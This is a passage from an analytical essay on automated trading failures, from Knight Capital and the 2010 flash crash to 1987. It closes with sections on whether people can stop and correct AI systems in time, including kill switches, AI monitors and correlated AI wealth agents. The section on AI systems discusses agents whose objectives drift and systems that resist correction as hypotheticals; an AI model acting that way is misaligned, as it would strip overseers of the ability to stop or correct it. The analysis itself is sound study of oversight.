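Pressure probably slowed people down too, but these cases do not show by how much. Knight's staff faced a confusing fault with poor monitoring tools, which would have delayed even a calm team. Firms in the 2010 flash crash would also have been delayed without the pressure, because they could not quickly answer their questions about data errors and cancelled trades.

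### Authority and means to stop

Someone at Knight could have disconnected its router without knowing what was wrong. The SEC found that Knight, which had no instructions for such a case, relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. A technology team's usual job is to get systems working again. Disconnecting the router meant deciding to stop serving customers, which is a business decision, and on 1 August someone needed to make it before the engineers had finished.

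The lack of clear instructions therefore explains much of Knight's delay and helps explain why diagnosis mattered so much. If a rule had required a shutdown once unexplained positions reached a certain size, staff could have acted without knowing about Power Peg. They would still have needed to work out which system to disconnect, or have permission to disconnect several.

This explanation does not fit Citigroup or HanMag. Citigroup's trader had the authority and the means to stop, but did not know there was anything to stop. HanMag's employee also had a way to stop the trading and used it.

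The mutual fund company behind the large E-mini sale in 2010 presumably could have cancelled its selling program, but a person watching the program would have seen it selling contracts at 9% of recent volume, as intended. The exchange could see the market breaking down, but it had not chosen the program's settings. The damage came from the sale combined with the state of the market, so the people who could most easily have stopped the selling may not have seen a fault.

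In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had sold more cautiously, combining some manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, according to the summary of the official report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). On 6 May, selling the same number took about 20 minutes. People had made the important decision before the sale, when they chose a program that ignored price and time and left themselves little opportunity to change their minds.

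Nobody had the authority to stop trading everywhere in the sterling or crypto markets, and better instructions to any one firm's staff would not have changed this. Even someone who could halt every sterling venue would have had only about 15 seconds before the market ran out of buyers.

### Stopping and repairing

Stopping a failure means preventing further damaging trades. Repairing it means finding and correcting the fault, and then dealing with whatever the trades have left behind. The two take different amounts of time:

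R (stop) = detection + decision + action

R (repair) = detection + diagnosis + decision + action + cleaning up

To survive, a firm only needs the time it takes to stop trading, R (stop), to be shorter than its recovery window, W. Knight probably had 25 to 35 minutes, and its staff detected the problem within the first few minutes, so they could have stopped trading in time even though they could not have repaired the system. HanMag had about one minute, which was probably too short for a person to stop trading even without diagnosing the problem first, so it needed an automatic stop.

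Skipping the diagnosis can also make the decision harder, because staff who do not know the cause cannot easily tell a serious fault from a false alarm. Firms that set a rule in advance have to accept some false alarms.

Stopping a trading system does not remove the positions a firm already has. Knight still held positions worth billions of dollars when its router stopped. The SEC found that the router had sent short sales without marking them as short, and that Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. Knight therefore had to find shares to deliver to the buyers, while its other positions could still lose money. Closing positions requires more trading, so a firm that disconnects everything may be unable to close them. It is better to disconnect the faulty system and keep a separate, supervised way to trade.

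A stop's effect on the whole market depends on whose orders it blocks. The E-mini's pause held back both buyers and sellers, but the firms' own pauses in 2010 and the pause in sterling futures did not, so a stop that is safe for whoever uses it may make prices worse for everyone else.

After the incident with test data in October 2011, Knight changed the system involved so that it would stop quoting once it had made a trade. This limited the damage that faulty quotes could do before someone looked at the system, whatever the cause. But a market maker that stops after every trade cannot serve the next customer until it resumes quoting, so a larger limit would be more practical on a busy system.

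### Perrow's theory and the missing controls

Knight's loss looks like a poor example of the unpreventable accidents that Perrow expected in complex, tightly coupled systems, because several ordinary precautions could have prevented it. The SEC thought a second check of the update, a retest of Power Peg in 2005 or proper monitoring of the e-mails could have exposed the problem beforehand. None of these measures required new technology or an understanding of the whole market.

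Perrow's theory describes part of what happened. Knight had left old code on its servers, moved a counter, reused a flag and missed one server during an update. None did much harm alone, but together they produced a fault that the staff found very hard to understand. Removing the new code was dangerous only because of the first three. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island.

Perrow claims that some accidents with several interacting causes are unavoidable, so having such causes is not enough to make Knight's accident an example of what he describes. An enforced limit on Knight's positions would have kept the accident small, even if no one had predicted how the causes would combine. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for explaining why Knight was slow to diagnose the problem than why it lost $460 million.

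A defender of Perrow could reply that people can always name a missing precaution afterwards, and that precautions fail too. Knight already had a formal process for checking its controls. In March 2012, its chief executive signed a certificate meant to confirm that the controls complied with the market access rule, but it mistakenly said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He did not notice the error, and the report he had received, with statements from eight senior employees, contained a similar one. All of them believed that the firm was following the rule. Another layer of checks might have caught the missing update, or people might have signed the paperwork for it without looking closely.

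Controls can interfere with the systems they protect. After the Flash Crash, US regulators considered price bands as a way to prevent trades at absurd prices while letting other trading continue. When bands of this kind were wrong in 2024, they may have stopped trading in shares that had no problem. Citigroup's 711 warnings were also a control, and their number made it easier for the trader to miss the important one.

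This argument is strongest for controls that many firms share or can affect a whole market. Wrong price bands affect every exchange that uses them, and many firms with similar automatic pauses may withdraw at once. The argument is much weaker for a limit inside one firm. If Knight had set its router to stop when the 33 Account passed its limit, a false alarm would have interrupted only a small part of US share trading, and other brokers could probably have handled the orders.

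The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents with changes that would prevent only the same problem from happening again. A firm that responds to every incident this way accumulates rules and exceptions that staff must remember and that can interact with each other, while a limit on total positions adds only one rule.

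## What the market rebounds show and do not show

The E-mini, US shares and the pound each regained most of their losses within minutes, and nobody directed the recovery. An optimist could conclude that automated markets correct themselves. If so, slow human responses would matter little, and the controls that Knight lacked would concern only firms that want to avoid ruin.

People who follow these markets disagree about what the rebounds show. Themis Trading disagreed with the financial columnist Matt Levine, saying that such glitches "are not funny, and not all that temporary". SEC chairman Mary Schapiro, quoted in *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value*, called 6 May 2010 "clearly a market failure", although prices had recovered the same afternoon. But optimists have a respectable theory of why prices recover after falling without news.

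### Why prices come back

If nothing has happened to make an asset less valuable, anyone who buys it after a sudden fall can expect a profit. The harder question is why the price has to fall so far before buyers step in. Grossman and Miller (1988), in *Liquidity and Market Structure*, answered it with a simple model. Someone wants to sell today, but the people who would happily own the shares will arrive only later. Market makers can buy the shares in the meantime, but they then bear the risk that bad news comes out while they hold them. They accept this risk only at a discount:

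discount = a × σ² × i / (1 + M)

Here i is the number of shares for sale and M is the number of market makers. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the price is until the later buyers arrive, and the coefficient a measures how much traders dislike risk. The seller immediately sells the fraction M / (1 + M) of the shares and keeps the rest until later.

Suppose everyone expects a share to be worth $100 when the later buyers arrive, with a standard deviation of $1, and someone wants to sell 10,000 shares. If a is 0.001, the formula's numerator is $10.

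| Market makers | Price today | Shares sold today | Market makers' expected profit, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | $99.50 | 9,500 | $4,750 |
| 9 | $99 | 9,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $98 | 8,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 | $95 | 5,000 | $25,000 |

When the later buyers arrive, the price returns to $100 on average. The market makers earn their money from this rebound, at the seller's expense.

A crash usually leaves fewer willing buyers and makes the price more uncertain. If five of nine market makers leave and the standard deviation doubles to $2, the discount rises from $1 to $8, even though the seller has the same number of shares to sell.

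In the model, a market maker pays a fixed cost to be present, whether or not anyone wants to trade. Market makers enter until their expected earnings just cover that cost, so the market has enough of them for ordinary sales. A sale ten times as large needs ten times the discount. Keeping enough market makers for a sale that comes once in ten years would mean paying most of them to sit idle between such sales.

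Huang and Wang (2008), in *Liquidity and Market Crashes*, tried to explain why such a rush to sell occurs. In their model, every potential seller has a matching potential buyer, but both have to pay to enter the market. Both also face risks they cannot easily get rid of, which make them less keen to own shares, so the seller has more reason to trade and the buyer has less. If entering costs $50 and trading would be worth $60 to the seller but only $45 to the buyer, only the seller enters.

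When traders have little need to trade, nobody enters the market and the price doesn't move. Once the need is large enough to justify the cost of entering, many sellers arrive with a lot to sell, and the price drops suddenly. The fall is temporary because the asset is worth as much as before. If the sellers had known something bad about it, the price would have stayed down.

Flash crashes fit this account only partly. Huang and Wang sought to explain crashes with a fast fall and a slow recovery, but the E-mini and the pound recovered within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the 2010 crash with a model by Pierre-Olivier Weill, in which professional intermediaries wait for the price to drop and buy as it recovers. In 2010, high-frequency traders and market makers accumulated contracts while the price was still falling. They had used up much of their limited capacity to hold contracts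 before the low, so much of the buying that raised the price again had to come from others.

### What a rebound depends on

Grossman and Miller's model assumes that prices will recover, so it cannot show that they will. In the model, later buyers want exactly as many shares as the first seller wanted to sell, and everyone agrees on what the shares are worth on average. In a real market, a rebound needs outside capital, a shared idea of value and enough time to check that the low price is a mistake.

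Outside capital can be slow to arrive even when there are bargains. Huang and Wang give the example of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998. Investors withdrew money from other funds in the same markets, and those withdrawals began to reverse only several quarters later. In 2010, by contrast, many of the firms that had stopped trading still had their capital and could return as soon as they decided it was safe.

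Buyers of the E-mini also had a fairly clear idea of its value. It tracks an index of 500 well-known companies, and traders could remember what the index had been worth ten minutes earlier. Market makers in share funds had more trouble because the prices they normally used to value a fund had become unreliable too.

The time traders need to check a price depends partly on how absurd it is. A trader who sees Accenture at one cent can be almost certain that something has gone wrong, but a 4% rise in a single company's shares could easily come from news the trader hasn't heard yet. This may be why some of the wildest prices of 2010 lasted only minutes, while the smaller distortions Knight caused lasted a day.

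These conditions can also fail together. A large fall uses up the capital of people who have already bought and makes everyone else less sure what the asset is worth. Customers who have borrowed to invest may not be able to wait for a recovery, as the crypto liquidations of October 2025 showed.

### The shares that Knight traded

After an ordinary crash, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the trading itself. If a company's shares fall and become harder to trade on the same day, bad news may have caused both. Knight's error came closer to an experiment, because the positions its router built up in 154 stocks had nothing to do with how the companies were doing.

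Bogousslavsky and colleagues used this accident to study how a burst of meaningless trading affects a stock. Their sample included the stocks in which Knight built up large positions. They tracked the usual measures of liquidity, such as the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, the quantity on offer and how far a trade moves the price. They also had proprietary data on what large investors, such as funds, paid to trade.

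They measured those investors' costs in two ways. Suppose a fund decides to buy 100,000 shares when the price is $20.00 and ends up paying $20.06 on average. Its "implementation shortfall" is 6 cents a share, or $6,000 in total. The second measure compares the fund's price with the average across all trading that day, weighted by volume. If the market average was $20.04, the fund paid 2 cents a share more than that average.

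During the malfunction, the stocks moved by about 4% and became much harder to trade. Prices and spreads were back to normal after a day, but large investors' trading costs stayed significantly higher for more than a week.

Spreads alone would not have shown this. In *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents*, an earlier version of the study, Sağlam, Bogousslavsky and Collin-Dufresne (2015) noted that the quick return of spreads suggested a resilient market. But a fund buying 100,000 shares needs good offers for hours, perhaps days, while someone buying 100 needs only one. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that spreads and large investors' costs were only weakly related even at other times.

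They connect the lasting costs with "slow-moving capital", the idea that money takes time to reach the places where it would earn most. Another reason may be that Knight did less business as a market maker after the error. Goldman Sachs may also have been selling the positions it had taken over from Knight. In any of these cases, investors uninvolved in the error paid part of its cost.

The damage also spread to options. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. A firm that sells an option normally protects itself by trading the underlying share, so it charges more when it doesn't know how much those trades will cost.

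### Forty small flash events in London

Very large crashes are too rare to show much about how markets usually recover. Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018) studied smaller ones in *How do participants behave during Flash events?*, a research note for the FCA. They searched the complete order books for shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized UK companies, on the London Stock Exchange and its main competitors from January 2014 to June 2015.

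An event counted only if the price moved by at least 1% and by more than three times its usual variation over the previous 20 trading days. At least half the move had to reverse within 30 minutes, trading had to be unusually heavy, and the event had to affect at least two trading venues. The researchers excluded events that involved news or set off an automatic pause on the London Stock Exchange.

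This left 22 crashes and 18 upward spikes over 18 months, with average moves of roughly 2.5% to 3.5%. The price reached its extreme in less than a second in ten cases and took about ten minutes in the slowest.

The study divided trading firms into three groups. "Hybrid" firms are mostly large investment banks, which trade mainly for customers but may use technology as fast as high-frequency traders' technology. Realised profits come from completed trades, and unrealised profits are estimates for what a firm still held at the end.

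| | High-frequency traders | Hybrid firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 33 | 29 | 190 |
| Usual share of trading | About 30% | About 60% | Less than 10% |
| Share during the events | 21% | 74% | 5% |
| Average realised profit per event | £2,200 | −£633 | £1,177 |
| Average unrealised profit per event | −£2,613 | −£1,587 | £1,491 |

The hybrid firms did the most to push prices away from their normal level. They also supplied most of the orders that others traded against, although the firms supplying those orders were usually not the ones pushing prices. The banks may have been carrying out customers' instructions, including stop-loss orders, but the data could not separate customers' trades from the banks' own.

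High-frequency traders at first traded mostly against the price movement and later joined it. In the fastest events, they cancelled their best offers and replaced them only after the pressure had eased. In slower events, they kept placing orders but at worse prices. This withdrawal differs from the one in 2010, when some firms left the market completely, but it also leaves the next seller with a lower price.

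Aquilina and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made small profits on average because they were quick enough to manage their risks. The evidence for this is thin, because these traders lost about £400 per event when realised and unrealised profits are added together. Aquilina and colleagues attribute the unrealised losses to a single event, without which the average would have been a gain of £606.

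The order books recovered more slowly than the prices. Traders used up waiting orders faster than anyone replaced them, so the books were much thinner by the time prices turned and remained thin after the events ended. High-frequency traders usually took longer than hybrid firms to offer normal quantities at the best prices again, especially in the most heavily traded shares. A price chart would look normal at a time when another large sale could have moved the price further than the first did.

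### A recovered price and an unrecovered loss

An investor owns 1,000 shares priced at $50 and has a stop-loss order at $45. The price plunges, and the order sells all the shares at the bottom, for $40 each. Whether the investor is worse off than if they had kept the shares depends on what the price does next.

| Later price | Value of 1,000 shares if kept | Cash from the sale | Effect of the stop-loss order |
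|---|---|---|---|
| $49.50 | $49,500 | $40,000 | $9,500 worse off |
| $40 | $40,000 | $40,000 | None |
| $30 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 better off |

The investor is $9,500 worse off only because the price recovered, and can buy back only 808 shares with the $40,000. The order would have cost the investor nothing compared with waiting if the price had stayed at $40, and would have prevented further losses if the price had kept falling.

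Contrary to the optimist's argument, a complete price recovery gives this investor the largest possible loss from the sale, unless somebody cancels the trade. On 6 May 2010, the exchanges would not have cancelled a sale at 20% below the earlier price.

Knight was in a similar position on a far larger scale. It lost money as prices returned to normal, and it needed a rescue.

### The falls that nobody calls flash crashes

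Flash crashes reverse by definition, so a list of them cannot tell us how often sudden falls do so.

The FCA study included only price moves that reversed by half within 30 minutes. It is good evidence about how traders behave in events that reverse, but it cannot show how common other events are. If 70 out of 100 sudden falls with no obvious cause in automated markets reversed that quickly, a study with this rule would include only those 70 and find that prices recovered every time.

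Requiring that there be no news can make the problem worse, because people usually look for a cause after the event and will probably look harder if the price stays down. If the pound had remained at $1.15 on 7 October 2016, the newspaper story about François Hollande's views on Brexit might have seemed an adequate explanation. Because the pound rebounded, investigators could more easily see that the story was too minor to explain the fall.

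It would be better to choose events only by the size and speed of the fall, and then see what happened next. Neil Johnson and colleagues chose their 18,520 very fast price moves in roughly this way. Even a high rate of reversal among such small events would be weak evidence about the largest ones, because a 1% fall in one share does not use up the capital of the whole market.

### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%, the largest one-day percentage fall in its history. This brought its loss over four trading days to 31%, and US shares had lost about $1 trillion in value. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, noted that only about 3% of all publicly traded shares had changed hands.

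Part of the selling followed fixed rules. Many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which a computer model calculated how much of a portfolio to keep in shares. If prices fell, that amount fell too, and the investor was meant to sell some shares. For example, if a fund has $70 million in shares and $30 million in cash, a 10% fall in share prices leaves it with $63 million in shares. The model's new target might be $50 million, which would mean selling $13 million. This works for one fund, but if many funds do it at once, their sales can push prices down and lower the models' targets again, which leads to more selling.

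The strategy was much slower than modern trading software. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson 2006) explains that the insurers ran their models only from time to time and then traded in batches, usually in futures. Like the program that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts in 2010, the insurers set no minimum price, and the task force called their sales "mechanical, price-insensitive selling".

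The fall began with real news on 14 October, when the government reported a larger trade deficit than expected and the press reported a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday, the S&P 500 was down more than 9% for the week. The insurers had not yet made all the sales their models required, and other investors knew it. Some sold first to get a better price, so traders who might have bought from the insurers were competing with them to sell.

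On Monday, portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of futures sales, excluding those by market makers. Three of them sold futures equivalent to $2.8 billion of shares, and three sold just under $2 billion of actual shares. Reports of completed trades on the NYSE ran more than an hour late, so investors didn't know whether their orders had gone through.

Market makers were running out of capital. According to Grossman and Miller, many of the smaller ones in Chicago had left the trading floor by late Monday morning, and the rest would take on large positions only at far lower prices than usual. By early Tuesday afternoon, an order that would have moved the futures price one or two steps the week before could move it 10 or 20 times as far.

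The exchange's own safeguards also used up capital. Futures traders must deposit more cash when their positions lose value, and on 19 October the Chicago exchange demanded about ten times the usual amount. It collected this money from the losers well before it paid the winners, so even traders who were making money had less cash to buy with until they were paid.

An account published by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) describes what this was like on one trading desk that specialised in the kind of trade that should correct false prices. The desk cut the positions that were hardest to defend instead of buying, because the firm depended on short-term loans and was worried about surviving. The positions it managed to keep made good profits in 1988, so the bargains were real, but the traders who recognised them could not afford to buy more.

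#### The partial recovery

Prices began to recover on Tuesday, with a good deal of help. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply money to the financial system, and it pushed down short-term interest rates. Its officials called the large New York banks to encourage them to lend to securities firms. Citicorp's chairman said that after one such call, the bank's lending to these firms rose to $1.4 billion, from its usual $200–400 million. That afternoon, many large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares.

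Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* quotes Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, on the loans. He argued that they must have been unprofitable for the banks, since otherwise the banks would not have needed persuading to make them. The expected profit from buying cheap shares was therefore not enough by itself to bring in the money.

Grossman and Miller wrote that by the end of Tuesday, prices were nearly back to where they had been before Monday's midday collapse. Even on this favourable account, shares were still well below Friday's close, because prices had already dropped about 10% at Monday's opening. Investors also expected much larger swings than before, judging by option prices. Implied volatility, the usual measure of these expectations, had been around 25% until mid-October. It reached about 150% on Tuesday, fell to around 100% for the rest of October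 and was near 50% for the rest of the year.

#### The dispute over the cause

October 1987 is a strong counterexample to the optimistic argument only if automatic selling caused much of the fall, and official bodies disagreed about that at the time. The SEC thought portfolio insurance had distorted prices and discouraged other investors from buying. A committee appointed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange said portfolio insurance had contributed significantly to selling in futures but could not explain the size of the crash. Merton Miller, of Grossman and Miller, chaired that committee, and the exchange had an interest in defending its futures market. But the acting head of the CFTC was even more sceptical that portfolio insurance was to blame, and said the trading records did not match the theory of a spiral between futures and shares.

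The best evidence against blaming portfolio insurance comes from other countries. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month. In local currency, the US had the fifth smallest fall, and several Asian markets had started to drop sharply before New York opened on the Monday. Portfolio insurance was concentrated in the US, so it can hardly have been the main cause of a worldwide crash. *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* also uses the similarity between countries to question any explanation based on events in just one country.

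Portfolio insurance could still have made the US market fall faster and further. Wigmore (1998) combines the two views in *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash*. He attributes the crash to panic selling by the public, foreigners and institutions worried about high share prices, rising interest rates and policy disputes. He says the insurers' large orders then overwhelmed the specialists, the NYSE's official market makers.

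*Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) suggests instead that there was no reason to expect prices to recover, because they had been too high before the crash. Portfolio insurers' models buy when prices rise, whatever the companies are worth, but other investors pushed prices up further because they took this buying as a sign that somebody had good news. When investors learned how much of the buying had been automatic, prices fell to a more sensible level.

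If this is right, the software distorted prices during the rise, and the crash was at least partly the correction. October 1987 would then be a poor example of a market failing to recover from a mistaken fall. It would still be a problem for the optimist, because rule-following programs would have helped keep prices too high for months without anyone correcting them.

Nobody buying on the Monday afternoon of the 1987 crash could have known which of these accounts was true. Someone who bought the E-mini at its low in 2010 faced the same uncertainty, and the purchase looked obvious only after the rebound. The authorities in 1987 had a night to prepare a public statement and phone calls to the banks. The pound reached its low in 2016 in about 40 seconds, too fast for such help, so its rebound depended entirely on private buyers returning.

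## What the cases say about AI systems without persistent goals

One argument for worrying less about AI systems without persistent goals runs as follows:

1. An AI system without persistent goals does not resist correction.
2. If a system does not resist correction, people can correct its failures in time.
3. A failure that people correct in time is not catastrophic.
4. Therefore, the failures of AI systems without persistent goals are not catastrophic.

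"Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to a whole society. Losing a large amount of money does not count by itself.

The market cases support the claim that systems without persistent goals do not resist being stopped. Knight's router, HanMag's program and Citigroup's orders all stopped once someone applied a stop to the right system. This is partly true by definition, since software that resisted would not count as lacking persistent goals. But a system can be hard to stop without resisting. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders, and Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. The resistance in these cases came from people. The crypto exchanges had financial reasons to keep their liquidation software running, and the hedge fund Cassia refused to return what it had made from HanMag.

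The claim that people can correct an unresisting system in time is false as it stands. HanMag's program did nothing to stop the employee who unplugged it, but its losses had probably used up the firm's equity more than a minute earlier. Knight also stopped too late to survive without outside money. Resistance is only one of the things that can lengthen the response time:

R = detection + diagnosis + decision + action + overcoming resistance

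If a system has no persistent goals, the last term is zero. People can still be too late if the other four add up to more than the recovery window, W.

A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that people can correct such a system in time if they have prepared. The cases fit this claim much better. A working limit on Knight's 33 Account would have stopped the router in about a second, and the price limits that Korea introduced in 2014 would have blocked HanMag's worst orders. But the weaker claim implies only that people could prevent a catastrophe, and many disasters that happened were also preventable.

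The harm a failure does before somebody stops it is roughly its rate of damage multiplied by the response time, so a late stop leads to catastrophe only if that rate is high enough. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and it would eventually have run out of money or of firms willing to trade with it. None of the cases came near the scale of a catastrophe, so they count against a step in the argument but can't show that its conclusion is wrong.

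### How writers on AI have used these events

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws several lessons from the 2010 Flash Crash near the beginning of *Superintelligence* (2014). Simple programs can interact in ways that nobody expected. A program can also keep applying a sensible assumption after it has stopped being true, such as that high trading volume means there are plenty of buyers. Bostrom adds that automation helped to end the crash as well as to cause it, because the exchange had installed a pause that triggered without human action. He takes this as an early example of why safety measures may have to be in place beforehand and work automatically.

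The point about volume fits the sell program's 9% rule very well. The lesson about automatic safeguards is sound for a firm like HanMag, which had about a minute to respond. The Flash Crash supports that lesson less strongly, because nobody has shown that the trading pause caused the rebound, and the similar pause in sterling futures may have driven buyers away.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, uses Knight and the Flash Crash in *Army of None* (2018). He worries about a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on two sides react to each other and escalate the fighting before commanders understand what is happening. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but no equivalent authority can pause fighting between two armies. In an earlier report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre proposed judging a weapon partly by how much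 damage it could do before a person regained control. This test is close to comparing R with W, and it does not depend on whether the weapon has goals.

The crypto liquidations of October 2025 are a better parallel for a flash war than the E-mini crash. Each exchange had good reason to keep liquidating unless the others paused too, and opposing commanders might be in the same position. But the market cases cannot show how likely a flash war is, because they involved firms that wanted to trade with one another and the losses were financial.

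Matthijs Maas applies Perrow's theory of accidents to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018) and argues that even narrow AI applications are often opaque, tightly coupled to other systems and deployed in competitive settings. Their failures can therefore spread quickly and be hard to contain or even to detect in time. This challenges the argument's assumption that a system can be corrected if it does not resist correction.

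Maas also suggests that large, cascading errors are inevitable. The sterling crash fits this claim fairly well, since nobody controlled the whole market and investigators never found the trigger. Knight's loss is a weaker example because an ordinary position limit would have kept it small.

### The case that markets contain their failures

Someone could read the same history as good news. Automated markets have handled enormous trading volumes for decades, and their worst software failures ruined or nearly ruined individual firms without bringing down the financial system. Institutions also learned from most of these events. US exchanges introduced coordinated pauses after 2010, Korea introduced price limits after HanMag's failure, and Citigroup blocked oversized baskets within two weeks of its error.

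This is a serious argument, and a stronger one than price rebounds, which leave many people's losses in place. It suggests that a society can live with software that sometimes fails badly, as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. HanMag's failure prompted price limits, but they came too late to help HanMag. If the first failure of some new kind of system were catastrophic, nobody could add the missing control afterwards. Learning in markets was also imperfect, since the rule requiring automatic limits was already in force when Knight failed without them.

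Official statements about AI in finance offer limited support for the optimistic view. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee took a similar view in April 2026 but warned that the risks could rise rapidly, the journalist Andy Bruce reported. These assessments concerned how firms were using AI at the time, and a firm's use of an AI agent only for research doesn't show that it could contain one that trades.

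### What may not carry over

Markets have several features that help people notice, limit or undo a failure. An AI system used elsewhere may operate without some of them.

| Feature of the market cases | How it helped | Effect of its absence on the recovery window |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed price | Traders could see that a price was absurd | Shorter |
| Power to cancel trades | Exchanges returned some sellers' shares | Shorter for the people harmed |
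| Outside buyers | They brought the price back | Shorter |
| A narrow domain | The software could only trade | Usually shorter, but longer where the work is slow |
| Simple code | Engineers could read the rules and find the fault | Little direct effect, but a longer response time |

When a market has an agreed price, people can see from it that something is wrong, and buyers have a reason to push the price back before the damage spreads. An AI system that assesses benefit claims has no public number that drops by 9% when it starts rejecting the wrong people. Harm could build up for months before anyone noticed, and some of it, such as an eviction, would by then be hard to reverse.

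If exchanges had lacked the power to cancel trades on 6 May 2010, each seller's recovery window would have closed when the order executed. But some firms stayed out of the market that afternoon partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel their trades, so a firm rule against cancellation might have helped the market as a whole by bringing buyers back sooner.

Outside buyers matter because they can end a fall that nobody understands. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) suggests that AI traders could make them less dependable. In its model, market making collapses once conditions pass a threshold. The model also has "hysteresis", which means that conditions must improve beyond that threshold before the market makers return. Outside finance, there may be nobody who profits from stepping in. If software sends the wrong chemical into a water supply,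 for example, no one can make a profit by taking it out.

Knight's router could do great damage, but only by buying and selling shares. A system that can also send messages, change other software or run equipment could cause harm in more ways, and some of that harm would be irreversible. The harm might also happen more slowly, as it did with Citigroup's execution program. If an AI system made a mistake in designing a building, months might pass before construction began, leaving plenty of time for somebody to check the plans.

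Complex code is the least clear-cut item on the list because it could make recovery harder or easier. Knight's engineers could eventually read their router's rules and find Power Peg, but nobody can read a neural network that way. Diagnosis would take longer, although people can sometimes stop a system without diagnosing it. But simple code lacks common sense. Power Peg kept buying shares for an order that had been complete for half an hour, which a capable language model might have recognised as absurd. If the model had then stopped to ask, the recovery window would have been longer.

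### Could AI speed up the response as well?

Capable AI could also shorten the response time. A language model could have read the 97 e-mails that Knight's staff missed before the market opened and compared them with the past week's changes to the router. It could also have read all 711 of Citigroup's warnings, although it would have faced the same missing index price as the trader.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, expects central banks to use AI to spot how things might go wrong. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June (Breeden, 2026), she suggested that AI agents could do this by combining many kinds of data, perhaps using a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how firms interact. She thought that relying on a person to oversee every action of an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, and raised the possibility of circuit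 breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

Some proposed ways of stopping a failing system would not require anyone to understand it. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) argues that withdrawing an AI agent's access to payment networks could serve as a kill switch, because the agent could then do little at a meaningful scale. R would then no longer include diagnosis. But the firm would still hold its existing positions, as Knight did.

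Faster detection would have helped most at Citigroup and Knight. It would have helped much less in the sterling crash, where nobody could stop trading on every venue. It could even do harm if it led many firms to withdraw at once, as their automatic pauses did in 2010.

AI monitors may also be more alike than their owners realise. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested how language models traded in a range of scenarios. After removing the part of each model's behaviour that was a correct response to an asset being underpriced or overpriced, it found that the remaining behaviour was more similar among more capable models. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference to this similarity. The study tested traders, not monitors, but a firm that uses one company's model to check another's may be getting a less independent check than it expects.

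AI improves a firm's chance of recovering from a fault only if it shortens R relative to W. If AI lets a firm detect faults twice as fast but also lets the faulty system lose money twice as fast, the firm is no better off.

### Wealth agents that sell together

In June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. AI agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile, especially if their objectives have drifted from what people intended. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when AI agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

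The most detailed model of agents selling together comes from Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. It concerns AI agents that manage savings for ordinary investors. The simulated agents follow fixed rules, so they are close to the software without persistent goals in the argument. Every agent goes through the same steps:

1. It forms a view of which shares will do well. Part of this view is common to all AI models, part depends on the model's provider and part on the client.
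2. When the client talks to it, which happens more often after a big market move, it updates the portfolio it is aiming for.
3. Every day, it runs an automatic risk check. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes too volatile. Separately, 30% halve them after the client has lost more than 15% from a previous peak.
4. It makes the necessary trades at once, and the combined trades of all the agents move prices.

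Kohli ran the agents on simulated price histories built from the real returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli assumed the share of the market that the agents manage, usually 5%.

However many clients there are, their agents behave like only a few independent investors. Kohli's formula for the effective number is

N = 1 / ((1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H))

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client, c is how much different providers' models agree, and H is how concentrated the providers are, with 1 meaning a single provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, and uses data on chatbot use to set H at 0.66, which gives N = 2.0. Even with a huge number of equally small providers, N would rise only to 3.5, because their models would still partly agree.

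In the model, similar opinions cause crowding in particular shares rather than market-wide crashes, because an agent that dislikes one share usually buys another with the money. The large falls come mainly from the risk checks, which lead many agents to reduce their holdings at the same time. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same way in 1987.

| Agents' share of the market | Fall caused by the agents in the worst 1% of five-day periods |
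|---|---|
| 1% | At least 0.62% |
| 5% | At least 1.41% |
| 15% | At least 2.16% |

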